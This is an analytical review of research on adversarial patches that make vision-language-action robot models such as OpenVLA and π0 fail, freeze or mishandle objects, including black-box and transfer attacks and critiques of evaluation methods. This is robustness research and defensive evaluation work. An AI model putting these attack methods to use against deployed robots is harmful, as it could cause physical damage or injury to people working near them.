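None of the six attack studies discussed here reports confidence or margins as a result, even for the models that choose between bins.

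### The first systematic study

Taowen Wang and colleagues used adversarial patches to attack four versions of OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and each version was trained on one suite. The researchers ran every task 50 times, or 500 runs per suite. They had full access to the models they used to make the patches, and placed each patch where it covered neither the robot nor the objects.

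They compared an ordinary untargeted classifier attack, which lowers the probability of the right bin, with three attacks designed for robots. One pushes each number towards whichever end of its range is further from the right value. Another turns the gripper's movement away from its proper direction. The third is targeted, and raises the probability of a chosen value, in this case zero. The table gives the average success rate of the robot when the attacks aimed at the three position numbers:

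| Patch | Made on a LIBERO model | Made on a model trained on real robot data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Random noise | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary untargeted attack | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Wrong direction | 10.3% | 29.3% |
| Largest deviation | 0% | 0% |
| Targeted at zero | 0% | 13.4% |

The tests in the last column, which the study labels "Physical", also took place in simulation. When the patch came from a LIBERO model, the ordinary classifier attack was enough to stop nearly every task. The largest-deviation attack had a clear advantage only when the patch was transferred from a model trained on different data.

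That attack has a weakness similar to the one in Sotgiu and colleagues' objective. It works on the probability-weighted average of the bins, which changes smoothly, but the arm uses only the most likely bin. For example, if the right bin is 100 and the attacker is pushing towards 256, putting 60% on bin 100 and 40% on bin 256 gives an average of 162. Putting 45% on bin 100 and 55% on bin 200 gives 155. The first option scores higher but leaves the movement unchanged, while the second would change it. This hardly mattered here because the robot's success rates were zero, but it could make a more robust model look better than it is.

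Some wrong movements didn't always stop the robot from completing its task. When the targeted attack set only the gripper's rotation about one axis, the robot still completed 32% of tasks overall and 63% of those in the Object suite. Wang and colleagues suggest that many tasks don't need this rotation.

They also tested the largest-deviation patch on a real UR10e arm, in 100 trials across three tasks, and report an attack success rate of just over 43%. Elsewhere they describe the 43% as a rise in failures. The two descriptions agree only if the arm never failed without the patch, and the paper doesn't report the real arm's success rate without it.

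### A larger deviation is not always worse

Taowen Wang and colleagues measure deviation by dividing the error in each number the model outputs by the largest error possible. For example, if the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, the largest possible error is 1.2. An output of −0.4 is off by 0.6, so its deviation is 50%.

By this measure, the wrong-direction attack caused larger errors than the ordinary untargeted attack (14.5% against 11.4%), but it made the robot fail less often (89.7% of runs against 99.5%). The same pattern held for patches made on real robot data.

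*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for π0 and RDT, two models that produce continuous movements. The researchers placed a patterned sphere with a radius of 3 cm in front of robots controlled by these models. They designed the pattern using only the models' outputs. Across 13 simulated tasks in simple scenes, with ten random seeds per task, average success fell from about 75% to 36% for π0 and from 57% to 26% for RDT. On a real two-armed robot, over five tasks, it fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT. The researchers did not test a plain sphere, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar object rather than its pattern.

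Their search rewarded both deviation and task failure. When they removed the reward for task failure, RDT's average deviation in simple scenes barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.18 of the normal distance between start and finish, but the drop in its success rate shrank from 32.3 to 18.6 percentage points. A detour through empty space only delays the arm, whereas a much smaller error as the gripper closes can make it lose the object.

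### How much the attacker needs to know

An attacker placing a patch in a robot's workspace may not know what the camera will record over the whole task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group despite the names, made patches from only the first 10 to 40 frames of a task in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. The attacker still needs information from inside the model, including which parts of the image the model links to the words in the instruction.

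They tested four versions of OpenVLA in LIBERO, with 1,000 runs per suite. The average success rate was 19.0% with patches made from 30 frames and 41.3% with patches made from 10. On a second model, Hume, the success rate with 30-frame patches was between 14% and 18%, depending on the suite.

These simulated results don't include a success rate without a patch, and the rate from the earlier study can't be used instead. Taowen Wang's group found that OpenVLA failed 46.3% of Long tasks without a patch, while one of the older attacks in the new comparison produced failures in only 12.0% of them. A patch is unlikely to have improved the robot's performance that much, so the two groups probably used different set-ups or counted failures differently.

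The real-robot test is more convincing. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE arm and mounted a printed patch, 18 cm square, in view of an overhead camera. In 50 trials per task with the patch and 50 without, the patch reduced success from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls. With only 50 trials, the 12% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 24%, but even 24% is far below the 72% achieved without the patch. A blank board of the same size would have been a useful control.

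Access to the inside of the model isn't essential either. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, and made some of them by sending images to the model and reading only the movements it returned. That took about 205,000 queries per patch. These are the average success rates in LIBERO:

| | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
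|---|---|---|
| No patch | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary picture as a patch | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial patch, full access | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, movements only | 14.0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues evidently reused the clean OpenVLA figures from Taowen Wang's group, since the two sets match to the decimal in every suite. A test also needs an unoptimised patch, because even an ordinary picture in the corner of the image lowered OpenVLA's score by 16 points, as the second row shows.

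*One Patch, Many Policies* describes an attacker who can't query the target model. The researchers made a patch with full access to one model, FastWAM, and used it unchanged against four others. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are, like FastWAM, world action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The other two, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA), are VLAs. The researchers searched for a patch that changed FastWAM's deep features as much as possible just before the step that turns them into movements, without aiming for any particular wrong movement.

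The simulated patch was 25 cm square and lay on the surface beneath an object that the task required. Each model made 400 attempts per condition:

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

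The patch transferred well, but on FastWAM, 33 of the 63 points lost came from the presence of a patch, regardless of its pattern. The adversarial pattern did more damage on each of the other four models than on the model it came from.

The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. When *One Patch, Many Policies* moved the same pattern to the centre of the table, the success rate was 50.5% for π0 and 81.3% for LaWAM. A defender who tested the patch in only one convenient place could easily conclude, wrongly, that the robot was safe.

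### Steering the robot

Han and colleagues counted the share of steps in which OpenVLA carried out a movement they had chosen, such as staying still, because a robot can fail a task without being under the attacker's control. Across 100 runs per suite, the share was 82.0% when the attacker had full access to OpenVLA and 67.3% when the attacker had access only to its movements. Without a patch, the share was 25.0%, because the chosen movement is sometimes part of the task.

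They also printed a patch and showed it to a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm froze when the patch appeared, resumed when they took it away, and froze again when they brought it back. This demonstrates control over the arm, but they don't report how many trials they ran, so the success rate is unknown.

*One Patch, Many Policies* tested a different kind of control, in which the attacker chooses which object the robot fails to handle. In six tasks with two movable objects, the researchers put the patch under the second one. With the patch in the table above, only 7 of 300 runs succeeded across all five models. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The second object may be harder, though, since any delay or error from the first part of the task carries over to it. A comparison with failed runs without the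 patch would have helped to show whether the robot failed at the second object because of the patch's position or because that object is harder.

### After the patch is removed

Unlike a classifier, which can mislabel one frame and label the next correctly, a robot has to continue from wherever its wrong movements left it. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the damage from an adversarial patch remains after the patch disappears.

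OpenVLA-OFT was tested on the Long and Goal suites, with 100 simulated episodes each. A digitally inserted patch, made with an existing attack called EDPA, covered 5% of the image. When the patch stayed in view throughout, success fell from 91% to 9% on Long and from 94% to 20% on Goal. With a random patch, success was 80% on Long and 95% on Goal.

Wu and colleagues then saved the simulation at several points after the patch had begun to affect the movements, removed the patch, and let the robot finish in the steps that remained. They did the same for robots that had faced other disturbances. Two of these added random errors to the movements, matched in size to the errors that the adversarial patch caused. This is the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task after about two seconds of disturbance:

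| Earlier disturbance | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Errors of matched size, changing direction | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Errors of matched size, constant direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

The figures cover the 69 Long and 89 Goal episodes in which all the disturbances could be compared. Neither the size of the errors nor their persistence in one direction explains the damage. Wu and colleagues don't identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that the patch's errors point away from what the task requires, which errors in a randomly chosen direction rarely do.

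"Not recovered" here means the robot ran out of steps. No object left the workspace in any episode, so the robot might have recovered in some of these runs if it had been given more steps.

The original OpenVLA, which chooses movements from discrete bins, did even worse, recovering in 3.0% of 33 episodes after an attack of the same length, compared with 42.4% after a random patch. The effect therefore isn't limited to models that output continuous movements, though the two models are closely related.

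Anyone repeating this test should check that a run restored from a saved state continues exactly as the original did. Wu and colleagues found that the simulator's standard snapshot left out part of the arm controller's state, which changed the first movement after a restart.

### Which parts of a classifier test still apply

Attack budgets and failure curves still apply to these robots, with some changes. Han and colleagues plotted failures against the area of the patch. With full access to the model, a patch covering 2% of the image made 77% of runs in the Spatial suite fail, and one covering 5% made 99% fail. Failures also rose from 49% with 128 queries per update to 100% with 2,048, so a tester who stopped at 128 would have greatly overstated the robot's robustness.

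A larger budget doesn't always help the attacker. Yang and colleagues found that a sphere with a radius of 5 cm did less damage than one of 3 cm, because it was more often partly outside the camera's view. An attacker with a larger pixel budget can still make a smaller change, but one given a 5 cm sphere can't use a 3 cm one instead, so robustness that rises with sphere size is not a sign of a broken attack.

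The curve should also start from the robot's clean success rate and show results for a random patch of each size next to those for the adversarial one. For the original OpenVLA on the Long suite, Wu and colleagues measured 54.2% success without a patch, 24.2% with a random one and 0.8% with the adversarial one. Without the random-patch result, a tester would blame the attack for a loss that an ordinary poster in view might also cause.

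Adaptive attacks matter as much here as they do for classifiers. Several of these studies tried simple defences such as JPEG compression or blurring, and the existing patches still worked. Wu and colleagues had more success by retraining OpenVLA-OFT on states that an attack had produced, then switching to the retrained model while a new patch was still in view. On the Long suite, switching after one block of eight movements raised the robot's success rate from 7.7% to 47.4%, but switching after five blocks raised it only to 20.5%. Ordinary adversarial training did about as well. Each figure comes from 26 episodes per training run. The new patches differed from the training patches but were not designed against the retrained model, so an attacker who knew about the retraining might do much better.

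Attack length needs the same care. VLAs build on pretrained image encoders, and Huang and colleagues found that frozen encoders can lose much of their apparent robustness under longer attacks.

Images can't be treated as separate tests for these robots, as they can for classifiers, because errors can build up from one step to the next. Suppose a patch adds 1 mm of sideways error to every movement. If the model never corrects it, the gripper is 10 cm off after 100 steps. If the model corrects a tenth of the offset at each step, the offset levels off at about 1 cm and shrinks to about a third of that within ten steps of the patch's removal. A test on single images would give both robots the same result because the error per image is the same, although one may drop a bottle that the other picks up.

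A robot that recovers from an attack may still take longer to finish its task, which a count of successes would miss. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues therefore use a second score that counts delay as well as failure. A failed run scores 100%, and a successful run scores the percentage of its spare steps that it used. With patches made from 30 frames, the failure rate was 81.0% and the average score was 89.3%, so the successful runs used about 44% of their spare steps on average.

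Failure rates are a poor measure of danger because an arm that freezes over the table counts the same as one that swings into a person. In the Long suite, Wu and colleagues also recorded how long the robot was in contact with its surroundings. The average was 8.9 steps under the adversarial patch and 0.5 without a disturbance. To assess the risk of injury, testers would also need to record force, speed and distance from people.

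Designers have also begun to adapt certified defences, which prove a limit on what an attacker can do. *CertVLA* (2026) reports certifiable robustness to physical visual attacks for several VLAs. Proving that a classifier's label can't change is enough to guarantee the result for that image. But proving that no single robot movement can be wrong by more than 1 mm would still allow the 10 cm error above, so a guarantee about the task also has to cover how the errors add up.
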